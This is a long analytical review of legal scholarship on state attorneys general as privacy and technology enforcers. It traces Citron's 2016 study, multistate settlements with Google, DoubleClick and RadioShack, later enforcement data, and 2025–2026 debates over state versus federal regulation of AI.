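# State attorneys general as regulators of technology and AI: the legal scholarship

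## What state attorneys general can do, and Citron's 2016 study of their privacy work

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of an American state. AGs represent the state in court, and since the late 1960s and 1970s they have also protected consumers by investigating and suing companies on the public's behalf. Voters elect the AG in 43 states, according to law professor Danielle Citron's *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016). In most of the others, the governor appoints the AG.

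A state attorney general's (AG's) main legal tool is the UDAP law, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts and practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, encouraged states to pass these laws. The typical UDAP law forbids companies from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, meaning in a way whose harms outweigh its benefits. Massachusetts and Connecticut do not require proof that consumers were harmed, while some states forbid only deception. An AG who wins can get a court order to stop the practice and a civil penalty, which in California is up to $2,500 per violation.

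A case often starts with a warning letter, and many end there because the company changes its practice. If it doesn't, the AG can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents or answers, on mere suspicion and before filing any lawsuit. Most investigations then close with an assurance of voluntary compliance (AVC), an informal agreement in which the company makes promises and usually pays money. If they don't reach one, the AG sues for a court judgment, though the two sides frequently settle and ask a judge to approve the terms. One office can do all of this alone, but when the conduct reaches consumers nationwide, several offices tend to combine in a multistate action. A small executive committee runs the investigation, and the states share what they learn and bargain together. If they sue, each state files its own suit.

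### The study and its evidence

Citron complained that privacy scholars had written about legislation, federal agencies and corporate privacy officers but had overlooked state attorneys general. Her 2016 article was the first in-depth study of their privacy work, and Harvard Law School still assigned it in its fall 2025 course on attorneys general.

Because so little had been written on the subject, Citron turned to primary sources. She sent public records requests to AG offices for warning letters, assurances of voluntary compliance, court filings, guidance and lobbying papers from 2010 onwards. Forty-two states and one territory supplied material. Four states refused because she was not a resident, Montana and Nebraska asked for fees ($4,255.76 in Nebraska's case), and New Jersey and South Dakota never answered. She also interviewed AGs from four states, one of them a former AG, and current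 and former staff from thirteen.

Citron found that fourteen offices led on privacy, among them California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Texas and Vermont. Twenty-seven states had joined investigations that the leading offices ran. Georgia, New Hampshire and Utah reported no privacy enforcement in the previous five years.

Much of this evidence comes from the enforcers. An AVC is good proof of what a company promised, but an interview with the lawyer who negotiated it is much weaker proof that the promise changed an industry or that the office moved faster than a federal agency would have. Citron did not survey companies or measure how long cases took. She had also advised California's AG, Kamala Harris, since the fall of 2014, as she discloses in a footnote, and some of her most striking examples come from Harris's office.

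### Why AGs might be fast, influential and coordinated

Citron argues that AGs can act quickly because of how their offices are set up. FTC staff need the support of a majority of commissioners, while staff in an AG's office need to persuade only one person. Kathleen McGee, who ran the internet bureau in New York's office, told her that "we do not have the politics of five commissioners." AGs also tend to hear about problems early, because residents complain to them directly and some statutes require companies to report. Vermont requires businesses to notify the AG within fourteen days of discovering a data breach, and in July 2014 alone the Vermont office was in touch with 31 companies, most of them national, to press for remedies. Most AGs are elected, and many want higher office, which gives them a reason to act on residents' complaints.

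This argument applies mainly to starting an investigation. One person in charge can approve it in an afternoon, but staff still have to read the documents and negotiate with the company's lawyers, and it is less clear why that work would go faster in a state office.

Norm-setting occurs when the terms an enforcer imposes on one company become the standard that others follow. It happens because a firm that sells across the country can build fifty versions of its product or one that satisfies the strictest state, and one version is usually cheaper. David Vogel, a political scientist, named this the "California effect" and thought it strongest when the rule comes from a powerful jurisdiction and has broad support from policy groups. Connecticut's AG, George Jepsen, told Citron that the same logic gives smaller states more influence than their size would suggest.

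That explains how a rule spreads from one state to a company's operations everywhere, but not how it reaches the company's rivals. For that, either the rivals have to read the settlement and worry about being next, or a legislature has to write the terms into law. In 2013, 39 AGs got Google to promise not to bypass the privacy settings in people's browsers without their affirmative consent. Citron wrote that it was an open question whether other companies would adopt the same rule. She thought AGs had the most influence when they backed up a settlement with legislation, guidance and further cases.

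Coordination among the offices depends on personal relationships. Staff from the leading offices belong to a privacy working group under the National Association of Attorneys General, the AGs' professional body. They hold monthly calls, discuss new breaches and take turns leading investigations. Texas often leads when a bankrupt company wants to sell customer data, and Connecticut and Illinois often lead on breaches. Smaller offices help review documents in cases they could not have run alone. A multistate settlement with the retailer TJX paid for privacy training for 44 lawyers from offices around the country.

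Citron acknowledges that cooperation among AGs could break down. An AG might undercut the group by offering a company a lenient deal, or leave the group to seek attention at home. She found that cooperation was far more common, though she heard this mostly from people who were cooperating.

### Four cases and how long they took

DoubleClick, an internet advertising company in New York, used cookies, small files that record which sites a browser visits, to track people across the web. It had bought a company that held data on offline consumer behavior and planned to combine the two sets of records. The FTC wrote to DoubleClick on February 8, 2000, according to CNNfn's *FTC probes DoubleClick* (2000). By the time the company shelved the plan, New York's AG had also opened an informal inquiry and Michigan's was threatening to sue, according to Internet News' *DoubleClick Brings Big Names Aboard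 to Address Privacy Concerns*.

The FTC closed its inquiry into DoubleClick in January 2001. The legal news service Out-Law reported that FTC staff had found no sign that the company used personal information in ways its privacy policy did not disclose. Ten states carried on with a broader theory. According to Citron, they argued that tracking people without clear notice was unfair even if the company had broken no promise. DoubleClick settled in late August 2002 for $450,000, the figure given in Pinsent Masons' *DoubleClick settles US privacy investigation*.

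Besides requiring the payment, the terms barred DoubleClick from using personally identifiable information to target ads, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Websites that used its service had to disclose its cookies in their own privacy policies. An outside reviewer would check compliance three times in four years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Gains Enhanced Privacy Protections in Consumer Protection Cases* (2002). The clause about client websites was a very direct form of norm-setting, because it bound companies that no AG had investigated. The following year California's AG, Bill Lockyer, proposed what became the first state law requiring commercial websites to post a privacy policy.

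The case fits poorly with Citron's argument about speed. She dates a lawsuit by the ten states to 2001, but Washington's AG announced the end of a 30-month investigation, which puts the start at about February 2000. The states and the FTC therefore began at roughly the same time. The FTC finished in 11 months without obtaining any terms, while the states took about a year and a half longer and won substantive ones.

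**Mobile apps in California.** In 2011 nearly three-quarters of the most downloaded mobile apps had no privacy policy. Harris interpreted Lockyer's law to cover apps as well as websites. On February 22, 2012, six companies that ran app stores, including Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, agreed to display apps' privacy policies so that people could read them before installing an app. That fall her office sent warning letters to 100 companies about their apps, giving them thirty days to comply or risk penalties of $2,500 per download. She also asked United Airlines on Twitter where its app's policy was, and United posted one within a day.

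Harris's office wrote to Delta on October 26, 2012, and sued on December 6 after the airline did not comply in time, according to the California Court of Appeal's *The People ex rel. Kamala Harris v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (2016). A trial judge dismissed the case on May 9, 2013, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal on May 25, 2016. Both held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted, or overrode, state law, so California could not apply its privacy statute to an airline's app in this way. But Skift's *Lawsuit against Delta's mobile app privacy violations dismissed* reports that, according to lawyers for both sides, the app had a privacy policy by the day of the trial judge's dismissal.

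To measure the campaign as a whole, Citron cites the share of free apps in Apple's store with a privacy policy, which rose from 40 percent in September 2011 to 84 percent in June 2012. The FTC credited Harris's agreement with the platforms for the spread of such policies. Citron thinks Harris's guidance, workshops, warning letters and litigation also deserve credit. The FTC's explanation fits the dates better, because the letters went out in October 2012 and the suit came in December, too late to explain that rise. But some of the increase may have come before the platform agreement, which was reached five months after the count starts. The episode does support the narrower point that one agreement with a handful of gatekeepers can reach thousands of smaller firms in a few months, which AGs could still find useful.

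Between 2008 and March 2010, the Google Street View cars that photographed streets for the company's mapping service also collected data from unsecured wireless networks, possibly including parts of people's emails. The states were already investigating in 2010, according to Hunton's *Google Enters into Multi-State Wi-Fi Settlement* (2013). Connecticut led an executive committee of eight states that spent two years investigating and negotiating, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Google Over Street View*.

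Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia signed the AVC, which took effect on March 12, 2013. Google paid $7 million, or about $180,000 per signatory on average. It had to delete the data and get people's consent before collecting any more. It also had to train its staff and run a nationwide campaign on protecting personal information (Maine Attorney General, *Maine Joins Multistate Settlement Over Google Street View*, 2013).

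The settlement is good evidence that attorneys general can coordinate, since thirty-nine offices agreed to a single text. The FTC brought no case over the same conduct, though the Federal Communications Commission fined Google in 2012 for failing to cooperate with its inquiry. The settlement came three years after the collection stopped and up to five years after it began, so it is weak evidence that attorneys general can act quickly.

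When the electronics retailer RadioShack went bankrupt, it proposed to sell its customer records, although it had promised in its privacy policy not to. The Texas AG objected in March 2015, and 37 other AGs followed. The FTC would have allowed a sale if the buyer accepted RadioShack's privacy policy or if customers agreed to the transfer. The AGs insisted on stronger protections, and RadioShack agreed to destroy most of the data, including Social Security numbers, phone numbers and dates of birth, and to cut what it sold from 170 data points per customer to 7.

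Citron cites a report of the settlement dated July 22, 2015, so the matter took four months at most. The AGs had experience from 2000, when the FTC and 44 AGs opposed a similar sale by the toy retailer Toysmart. There too, the FTC was willing to accept a qualified buyer but the states were not, and the customer data was eventually destroyed. The states then lobbied Congress to require a consumer privacy ombudsman in bankruptcy cases, which it did in 2005.

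Outside deadlines seem to explain much of the speed in these cases. California's privacy statute gives a company thirty days to post a policy after a warning, and a bankrupt retailer needs to close its sale. AGs took two and a half or three years when they had to investigate a large company and negotiate from scratch. Google's bypassing of browser settings allows a cleaner comparison of federal and state enforcement, because the FTC and the states both settled that case. By the dates in Citron's notes, the FTC announced its settlement in August 2012, six months after the press exposed the practice, and the states reached theirs in November 2013, after 21 months. The FTC's order covered the promise Google had already broken and placed no limit on its future conduct. The states had declined to join the FTC's deal, and they got a lasting ban.

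Citron's examples suggest that AGs get stronger terms than the FTC, but they are weaker evidence that AGs get them sooner. A few prominent cases can't settle whether AGs are faster, though. Citron did not choose them to illustrate speed, and warning letters that worked within a week would rarely make the news.

### What Citron thought AGs were doing badly

Most of these investigations end in an AVC, which is often weak. A company that breaks a typical AVC owes nothing automatically. The breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning it is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it, but the AG still has to sue over the underlying conduct and win. Companies like AVCs for this reason. Citron warned that AVCs are close to worthless for setting norms when firms regard them as "paper tigers."

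Some agreements avoid this problem. In Maryland and Iowa, a breach brings an immediate penalty, and multistate AVCs generally let the states enforce the terms directly. The big joint settlements are therefore easier to enforce than many agreements signed by a single office. Citron wanted this stronger enforcement everywhere, along with independent audits whose results go straight to the states. Some existing AVCs require an audit but have no provision for sending the results to the AG.

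Citron also wanted offices with enough resources to sue more often, because in a complaint they have to explain why a practice is unfair or deceptive, and other companies can learn from that. Offices differ a great deal in how often they sue rather than settle. Over five years, Texas reported eleven assurances of voluntary compliance (AVCs), seven settlement agreements and three judgments, while California filed five privacy lawsuits and signed no AVCs. She thought AGs should choose bolder targets too, and named data brokers, stalking apps and algorithms that score people on their likely health or job performance.

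Some AVCs come with non-disclosure agreements. The staff Citron interviewed defended this secrecy, saying it sometimes got a company to fix problems voluntarily. That may be right for that company, but rivals cannot follow terms they have never seen, so each secret agreement loses the wider influence that Citron says AGs have. She would let AGs weigh the value of trust but strongly favor publication. She also suggested that AGs follow the FTC in writing blog posts on the lessons of several recent settlements.

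Citron's last criticism is that AGs tell companies what is forbidden but rarely what is allowed. When the FTC drops an investigation, it sometimes publishes a closing letter, which Citron describes as an explanation of why the company's practices complied with the law. AGs issued no such letters on privacy. Advisory opinions raise the same issue. Sara Cable, an assistant AG in Massachusetts, told Citron that an office might hesitate to issue them because the technology changes, the opinion becomes outdated, and a company can later cite it against the office.

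Closing letters may also be less useful than Citron hoped. According to the FTC's *Closing Letters*, the agency may drop a case because of its priorities or resources, and may return to it later. The DoubleClick letter did contain a definite statement about the company's conduct, but it did not protect DoubleClick from ten states that were investigating the same cookies.

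## Objections and later studies of enforcement, 2016-2025

Many objections to AGs as regulators are older than Citron's article and come from antitrust, where states have long brought their own cases. The best-known critic was Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge. According to Proger's statement on antitrust and federalism, in 2001 Posner suggested taking away the states' power to bring antitrust suits, except where a private party could have sued. Posner returned to the subject in 2004, and *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States* lists him among the scholars who thought that AGs cared too much about elections and too little about economic efficiency, and that state standards diverged from federal ones.

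This critique applies only partly to privacy. An antitrust case usually requires an economic analysis of a whole market, while an AG can sometimes prove deception by comparing a company's privacy policy with what its software does. But understanding the software can also require technical expertise, and an AG has to win elections whatever the subject of the case.

### Expertise

The most damaging evidence on states' expertise came from Steven Ruckman, who had run the internet privacy unit in the Maryland attorney general's office. He told Citron that the FTC was the "mother ship" on data security because it had technical knowledge that states would struggle to reproduce. Citron's staffing figures support his view, even for two of the leading offices. New York's internet bureau had six attorneys and one data security technologist, while Connecticut, the first state with an independent privacy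 division, staffed it with two full-time attorneys and three part-timers.

Small units also lose knowledge easily. Maryland's AG, Doug Gansler, had set up Ruckman's unit. When Gansler's term ended in 2015, Ruckman left for private practice, and Citron couldn't yet tell whether privacy would remain a priority in Maryland. Texas kept its knowledge better because career staff continued to handle customer data in bankruptcies as administrations changed.

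Citron replies that offices can hire or borrow the skills they lack. California's first technical consultant, Ashkan Soltani, later led the FTC's technology unit, and Vermont kept a computer science professor on retainer. In a multistate action, a small office can rely on such experts without employing them. *In Defense of State Enforcement* (Conrad 2020) makes a similar point about antitrust, where the states employed more than 150 specialist attorneys. That averages about three per state, so this reply also depends on the states working together.

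States borrow from the FTC as well. In *Settling Data Protection Law* (2021), the law professor Elysa Dishman compared the reforms that the FTC and groups of AGs demand from companies after data breaches and privacy violations. Dishman found that AGs reuse terms the FTC has established and rely on its expertise and permanence to monitor compliance. In 2009, for example, 41 AGs had TJX adopt a security program that matched the one in the FTC's order. An office that copies a tested standard needs much less expertise than one that has to write its own. The objection is therefore strongest where the FTC has set no standard, and it would become stronger everywhere if the FTC stopped developing standards.

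### Ambition and lobbying

Duke law professor Margaret Lemos wrote, in a passage that Citron quotes, that elected AGs have an "incentive to make a name for themselves." An AG who wants to be governor may prefer to sue a famous defendant rather than a more harmful one, or to seek a large sum that makes headlines rather than terms that need years of supervision. As Cox, Widman and Totten note in *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (2018), Lemos also argued that the office's conflicts of interest can make AGs poor representatives of the consumers for whom they collect money.

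O.H. Skinner, who had worked on consumer cases for Arizona's AG, Mark Brnovich, made a related complaint in *Fixing Public Consumer Protection Enforcement* (2022). He argues that multistate actions move at a "glacial pace" and that offices spend the time trying to maximize civil penalties, which go to governments. In 2022 the states settled with Ford over vehicles from model years 2011 to 2014, and buyers received nothing. That November, 40 states settled with Google for nearly $400 million over location tracking, and when Skinner wrote, no state had announced plans to pass any of the money to consumers. He wants offices to make restitution their main goal and to set an early deadline for suing, settling or closing each case.

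His examples support the complaint about money better than the complaint about speed, because he counts from the date of the conduct, which may be years before any AG heard of it. Restitution is also an incomplete measure of success in privacy cases, where each person's loss may be small and the ban on future conduct may matter more. His main evidence that reform works is the record of his former boss, who recovered over $200 million for consumers in six years, more than the office had in the previous fourteen. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGs are fast, and it comes from someone who favors state enforcement.

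Another concern is that AGs now act as partisans. As Texas's AG, Greg Abbott described his workday as "I sue the federal government and I go home." In *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (2018), Lemos and Young judged AGs to be "fairly polarized," though they noted that few scholars had studied the question.

Lemos and Young distinguish "vertical" disputes, in which a state defends its freedom to govern itself against the federal government, from "horizontal" ones, in which groups of states compete to set policy for the whole country. Horizontal disputes tend to make polarization worse. A privacy settlement that changes a company's practices nationwide has a horizontal side, because it also affects people whose own AG might not have wanted it.

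Lemos and Young nonetheless defend state litigation on the whole. They argue that without it, class action lawyers and advocacy groups, who are not accountable to voters, would bring many of the same suits. This is a good reply to critics who want fewer lawsuits, but a weaker one to those who would rather leave the work to a federal agency. Lemos and Young also warn that courts and other politicians may turn against AGs whose suits look bitterly partisan.

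Elections might also make AGs too lenient, because campaigns need money. Eric Lipton of the New York Times reported in 2014 that lawyers and lobbyists used campaign contributions and corporate-sponsored conferences to press AGs to drop investigations or settle on favorable terms. Citron thinks such lobbying might explain why some AGs are cautious about enforcing privacy law. She gives two reasons why it hasn't stopped enforcement. Ambitious AGs have a reason to enforce, since they win votes by taking on companies that have mistreated consumers. And, as the law professor Mark Totten argued, lobbyists might capture any single AG but are unlikely to capture all fifty.

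Totten's argument is sound if one uncaptured office is enough and the offices are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that lobbyists had a 90 percent chance of winning over each office separately. Their chance of winning over all fifty would be about one in 200. But Citron counted only fourteen offices that led on privacy, and the chance of winning over all fourteen would be nearly one in four. The offices are also not fully independent. Republican AGs have had a national campaign association since 1999 and Democratic AGs since 2002, so a lobbyist can approach many of them in one place. Full capture still looks unlikely. Lobbyists seem more likely to persuade a few influential offices to stay out of a case or accept weaker terms.

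An AG's ambition can be both a problem and a remedy because it affects some decisions more than others. An ambitious AG has a strong reason to open a case when many voters know about the harm and dislike the company, but much less reason to pursue a data broker that few people have heard of, or to check four years later whether a company kept its promises. Lobbyists meet the least resistance in these less visible cases. *Antitrust Enforcement by State Attorneys General*, an analysis of all state actions between 1990 and 2008, concludes that the shift of enforcement to the states tied litigation to AGs' political incentives. That alone doesn't show that the suits were bad, since a popular case can also be justified.

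### Fifty separate suits

Companies have complained that more than fifty enforcers, each with its own laws, could pursue them over a single mistake. The US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute called this "swarm litigation." Sara Cable, a Massachusetts assistant attorney general, told Citron that the idea of all fifty offices pursuing a company separately is "an illusion." Citron agreed that this almost never happens, because offices short of money want partners and companies would rather negotiate once.

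Citron did find some overlap. New York and a separate multistate group both investigated the three big credit-reporting agencies and reached similar agreements with them. She accepts that this duplicated costs but thinks the pressure was useful because the agencies had ignored federal credit-reporting law for years.

Citron's answer is less convincing for small firms. The maker of a new app can have customers in every state on its first day, and may be unable to afford advice on fifty sets of rules. She suggests that such firms could hire specialist lawyers, or accept the risk of complying with most but not all of the rules, since enforcers tend to pursue larger companies. If small firms can cope only by not fully complying, overlapping rules burden them even when nobody sues.

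Google's bypassing of browser privacy settings shows what having two sets of enforcers can add. Apple's Safari browser blocked advertisers' tracking cookies by default. Google had promised to respect browser settings, but it used hidden code that imitated a user choosing to accept tracking. The FTC, which had long handled privacy by pursuing companies that broke their promises, required Google to pay $22.5 million and erase the cookies.

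The 39 attorneys general who turned down the FTC's deal took the broader view that secretly overriding a person's settings was unfair whether or not the company had promised anything. They won a ban but less money, $17 million.

Google therefore paid twice for the same conduct, but the states did more than repeat the FTC's work. In December 2014, six of them got the same terms from PointRoll, an advertising firm that had done the same thing. The PointRoll settlement isn't evidence that other companies copied Google's, because the states had to investigate PointRoll too. By 2016, no AG had proposed a law imposing the rule on everyone.

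States can also hinder one another. Skinner recommends that more states settle early and alone, which is close to the cheap separate deals that Citron feared. A "most-favored-nation" clause would protect these states by requiring a company that later pays other states more for the same claims to raise its earlier payment to match. In 2022 Texas settled opioid claims this way with the drugmaker Teva, as did Florida with Walgreens and Walmart, and each settlement was for more than $100 million. All three companies later reached multistate settlements.

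Skinner suggests that the early deals may have helped close the larger ones. The early deals may also have made bargaining harder for the remaining states, because every improvement they won would have cost the company extra in Texas or Florida. Skinner sees that pressure on the holdouts as a benefit, since it discourages them from spending years pursuing slightly more money. But it could be a serious problem for a state holding out for a stronger ban.

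### Lawmaking by settlement

Some critics object mainly to AGs making rules at all. Donald Gifford, a law professor, argued in a 2010 book on tobacco and lead paint litigation that AGs act as legislators when they use vague common law doctrines to build a national regulatory regime out of settlements. In 2001 William Pryor, then Alabama's AG, had argued much the same, saying that the states' tobacco suits had set a national policy that state legislatures and Congress should have set.

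Citron answered that privacy cases are different because AGs are enforcing statutes, mainly UDAP laws. That addresses the charge that they lack legislative authority. But "unfair" is a very broad term, and no legislature had said that it covered browser settings. The AGs decided that it did, and Google agreed to settle, so no court had to rule on whether they were right.

Dishman objects that a few lead AGs negotiate multistate settlements in private, with little input from outsiders, even though the terms can shape practice across the country. In the Google case, ten states sat on the executive committee. The AGs on such a committee answer to voters in their own states, but not to people elsewhere who are affected by the settlement. The FTC also regulates through settlements, partly because Congress made it hard for the agency to write general rules on unfair and deceptive practices, but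 Dishman thinks the multistate process is even less open. She would keep AGs in this role and reform how they settle.

Eric Stock, a former antitrust chief in New York's office, argues in *State Antitrust Enforcement in the National Economy* (2025) that states should rely on federal law when they use antitrust to influence national economic issues. AGs could still sue, but any one state would have less power to set the country's rules. This approach would help less with privacy, because there is no comprehensive federal privacy law.

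Law professors Robert Rabin, Hillel Levin and Timothy Lytton (2025) offer a fuller defense in *Using State Consumer Protection Law to Advance National Public Health and Environmental Policies*, a working paper listed by Stanford Law School. They give UDAP suits a "qualified endorsement" as policy tools, discussing suits over subjects including opioids, e-cigarettes, social media and climate change. They argue that legislatures wrote UDAP laws broadly so that enforcers could respond to new problems. They also argue that lawsuits force companies to disclose information, draw public attention to an issue and help build support for reform, which is especially useful where powerful interest groups dominate policy.

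They also rely on AGs' accountability to voters, but Dishman's point still applies, because that accountability stops at the state line. A state legislature can narrow its UDAP law or cut the AG's budget, and business groups know how to lobby for both. Congress can override the states altogether. These checks work best against an AG who has angered powerful companies, and they offer little to consumers who think a settlement was too weak.

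### What researchers have counted

For a long time nobody could test these arguments, because there was no national record of what AGs did. Cox and colleagues built one for 2014, collecting all 798 UDAP matters that the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the AGs and state consumer agencies resolved that year. They included settlements as well as court and administrative cases, and recorded nearly 200 variables for each, such as the defendant, the claims, the alleged harm and the relief.

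Cox and colleagues sorted state enforcers into seven groups, with a few outliers, by the number and type of their cases and by whether they led joint actions. The groups were non-enforcers, low-volume enforcers, "low-volume plus" enforcers, outsourcers, street cops, "street cops plus" and heavies. Some offices hardly enforce these laws at all, so it can be misleading to ask whether "the AGs" are good regulators. Cox and colleagues aimed only to describe these differences and left their causes to later work.

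Amy Widman repeated the study for 2018, the second year of the first Trump administration. According to her abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Widman article examines whether state agencies changed their UDAP enforcement*, states were using largely the same strategies as in 2014. The number of cases rose in all the states, not only in the six that had publicly promised to make up for weaker federal enforcement and had taken concrete steps to do so. Strategies were not closely related to party.

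Widman's findings are the best evidence against the view that partisanship drives consumer enforcement. They are compatible with Lemos and Young's, since many of Lemos and Young's examples are disputes over health care, immigration and climate policy, where the parties disagree far more than they do about fraud. Widman also found that compensation to the public fell in 2018 across all types of action. This lends some support to Skinner's complaint that more enforcement need not mean more money for consumers, though two years of data can't establish a trend.

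Bernstein and Frascella (2025) surveyed privacy enforcement from January 2020 to December 2024 in *State Attorneys General & Privacy*, a report from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supports AG enforcement. They drew on press releases from 56 offices, including those of five territories and the District of Columbia, and list more than 220 cases and settlements, 35 enforcement letters and 20 public investigations. Because they worked from public material, they would have missed the quiet warnings that Citron thought important. They say that their charts are not statistical conclusions.

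AGs coordinated much more on some subjects than on others. More than 90 percent of state participation in data breach cases came through multistate groups. Single states brought more than 90 percent of data privacy cases, which concern the collection or use of people's data without adequate consent. Actions over the design of online platforms, mostly about children's safety, rose sharply after 2022. Bernstein and Frascella take the rise as a strong sign that AGs were coordinating behind the scenes, but many offices could also have responded separately to the same public concern. Few cases were mainly about algorithms and automated systems.

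The Record's *State attorneys general stepping up privacy enforcement, watchdog finds* gives EPIC's total as more than 1,200 cases, including 564 on data breaches and 78 on data privacy. The gap probably arises because the larger figure counts a settlement once for every state that joined it. If 40 states joined one settlement and ten states each sued alone, multistate work would account for 80 percent of participation but only one of eleven cases. The 90 percent figure for data breaches may therefore exaggerate how often AGs start joint cases. This way of counting can't explain why single-state cases dominated in data privacy, because it makes joint work look more common. Citron describes AGs as usually cooperating, which fits the data breach cases well but the data privacy cases poorly.

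All three studies measure what enforcers did, not how companies behaved afterwards. A rise in cases could mean that AGs were working harder or that companies were breaking the law more often, and a fall could mean that AGs were neglecting enforcement or that earlier cases had deterred violations. Counting also gives a minor settlement the same weight as one that changes a product used by millions. To test norm-setting, a researcher would have to track how a company's rivals behaved before and after the company settled, and compare them with similar firms that had no reason to fear the same AGs.

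## How scholars extend the argument to AI, 2018-2026

In 2016 Citron was already urging AGs to look at algorithms that score people. Hessekiel, Kim and colleagues (2018) at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center then wrote AGs an introduction to AI, the *AGTech Forum Briefing Book*. Its "modest goal" was to explain how AI might affect the work AGs already did. They expected AGs to encounter AI in consumer devices, criminal forensics and the systems that states buy for themselves. In June 2026 the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) still listed the book as the AI resource on its emerging technology page, although it had also begun publishing an AI news brief.

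### Frazier's case for existing law

Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, argued in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* (2025) that AGs could regulate AI with the laws they already had. He saw a gap in consumer protection in March 2025, because the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI development and new state laws take time. Colorado's AI statute, for example, passed in 2024 but was not due to take effect until February 2026.

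UDAP laws, by contrast, were already in force, and they apply to any technology because they forbid a kind of conduct, such as exaggerating what a product can do. AGs apply them case by case, so they can respond to new harms without restricting research in advance. Frazier's main example is Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces, a company whose hospital software was less accurate than advertised, according to the AG. He concludes that state legislators should stop writing AI-specific rules, which may confuse developers and discourage useful products, and should invest in their AGs' offices instead.

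Frazier concedes that many of these offices lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI. He also thinks their complaint systems are confusing, so someone cheated by an AI agent may not know where to report it. The victim then gets no remedy, and the AG never learns of the problem. He suggests that outside experts train AG staff and that states look to India's national consumer hotline as a model. Some help has since arrived, at least for privacy. New hires and outside counsel strengthened state enforcement in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Four Privacy Enforcement Priorities Emerge Among States* (2026).

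These concessions weaken Frazier's case against AI-specific laws. He doubts that state regulators could tell risky products from safe ones, but AG offices have the same problem, and Colorado's statute left enforcement to the AG. Citron's argument about speed also depends on complaints. Complaints work well when a customer notices an unexpected charge, less well when a chatbot gives subtly wrong advice, and not at all when a danger hasn't hurt anyone yet.

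Citron's evidence also suggests that legislators can both fund AGs and pass specific laws. California's app campaign and Vermont's early warning of data breaches relied on such laws.

### Who should regulate frontier models

In September 2025 Frazier told a House subcommittee that regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, should be "squarely and exclusively" a national responsibility. He argues in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) that AI makes biological weapons easier to create and that defending against them is a national task. He also argues that developers can't afford fifty separate training runs, so one state's rules would change the model that everyone gets.

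Frazier contrasts this with a California law that the Supreme Court let stand in 2023, which regulates how farmers raise pigs whose meat is sold in the state. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, an essay based on the testimony, he writes that farmers can build new pens for the California market, but that training a second frontier model would be a billion-dollar undertaking.

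Frazier's testimony is compatible with his March article if building a model can be separated from selling it. Congress would govern how developers build models, while AGs would police unfair and deceptive practices where people use them. Frazier told the subcommittee that states should be encouraged to do such policing. But a settlement can easily affect how a model is built. If an AG shows that a chatbot harms children, the obvious remedy may be to retrain the model, which then reaches every state. Citron counts such spillover as a source of AGs' influence, whereas Frazier sees it as one state governing the residents of another.

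Frazier also maintains that states may not act on national questions just because Congress has not. The law professor David Rubenstein takes the opposite view in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), arguing that federal law can preempt state law but its absence cannot. He grants that a single national policy has some appeal, but thinks the country is far from agreeing on what it should achieve. Until it does, he argues, state action prevents any one institution from controlling the future of AI, though he doesn't assume that the states will make the right choices.

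Rubenstein's view is closer to how preemption usually works, so Frazier's argument is more persuasive as advice to Congress than as an account of what states may do now. Congress has been reluctant to take that advice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. In June 2026 two House members released a draft with a three-year ban.

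The worry about fifty training runs also applies to fewer laws than the debate suggests. Most state AI bills do not regulate how developers build their systems, according to a survey in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*

### Bargaining with a president

Matthew Gaske, of Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, proposes strengthening AGs through politics rather than funding. According to his abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Paper on State AGs and Federalist Technology Regulation*, UDAP laws can limit harm from new consumer technologies, but enforcement takes time. Presidents can move faster because technology companies want favorable policies and government contracts. AGs have something to offer a president because they choose which lawsuits to bring and their cases attract political attention. Gaske thinks partisan AGs could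 use this to negotiate with the president, who would adopt the states' expectations and communicate them to the industry. Companies might then comply without waiting for a court judgment.

This might make enforcement faster, but it could also make it depend on the AG's party. An AG from the president's party can offer support in court, while one from the other party may have little to offer except dropping a lawsuit. Both would be bargaining with decisions that should depend on whether someone broke the law. People in a state whose AG had nothing to trade could get less protection from the same company than people in other states. The next presidential election could also end the arrangement.

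AGs' behavior so far gives mixed evidence on how much party matters. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 AGs urged Congress to reject a moratorium on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Three weeks later, 23 AGs opposed efforts by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws. Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* also describes that group as bipartisan, but its only Republicans were the AGs of Tennessee and Utah. Republican AGs may have been less willing to oppose a federal agency under a Republican president than to lobby Congress. However, the letters raised different legal questions, so comparing them provides only weak evidence.

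Gaske's plan also needs a president who wants to strengthen state enforcement. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's AI law. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AG, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. An AG could still win concessions from such a president, but probably not on the rules the president most wants to remove.

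### State law or federal law

Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, would keep AGs as enforcers but replace the law they enforce. In *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects*, Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025) argue that Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users write, does not cover generative AI, which creates content itself. They argue that differences among state consumer laws will therefore matter much more now. Thirty states tell their courts to follow federal interpretations of the FTC Act. Of the other twenty, five treat federal cases as persuasive. States also differ in the remedies they allow.

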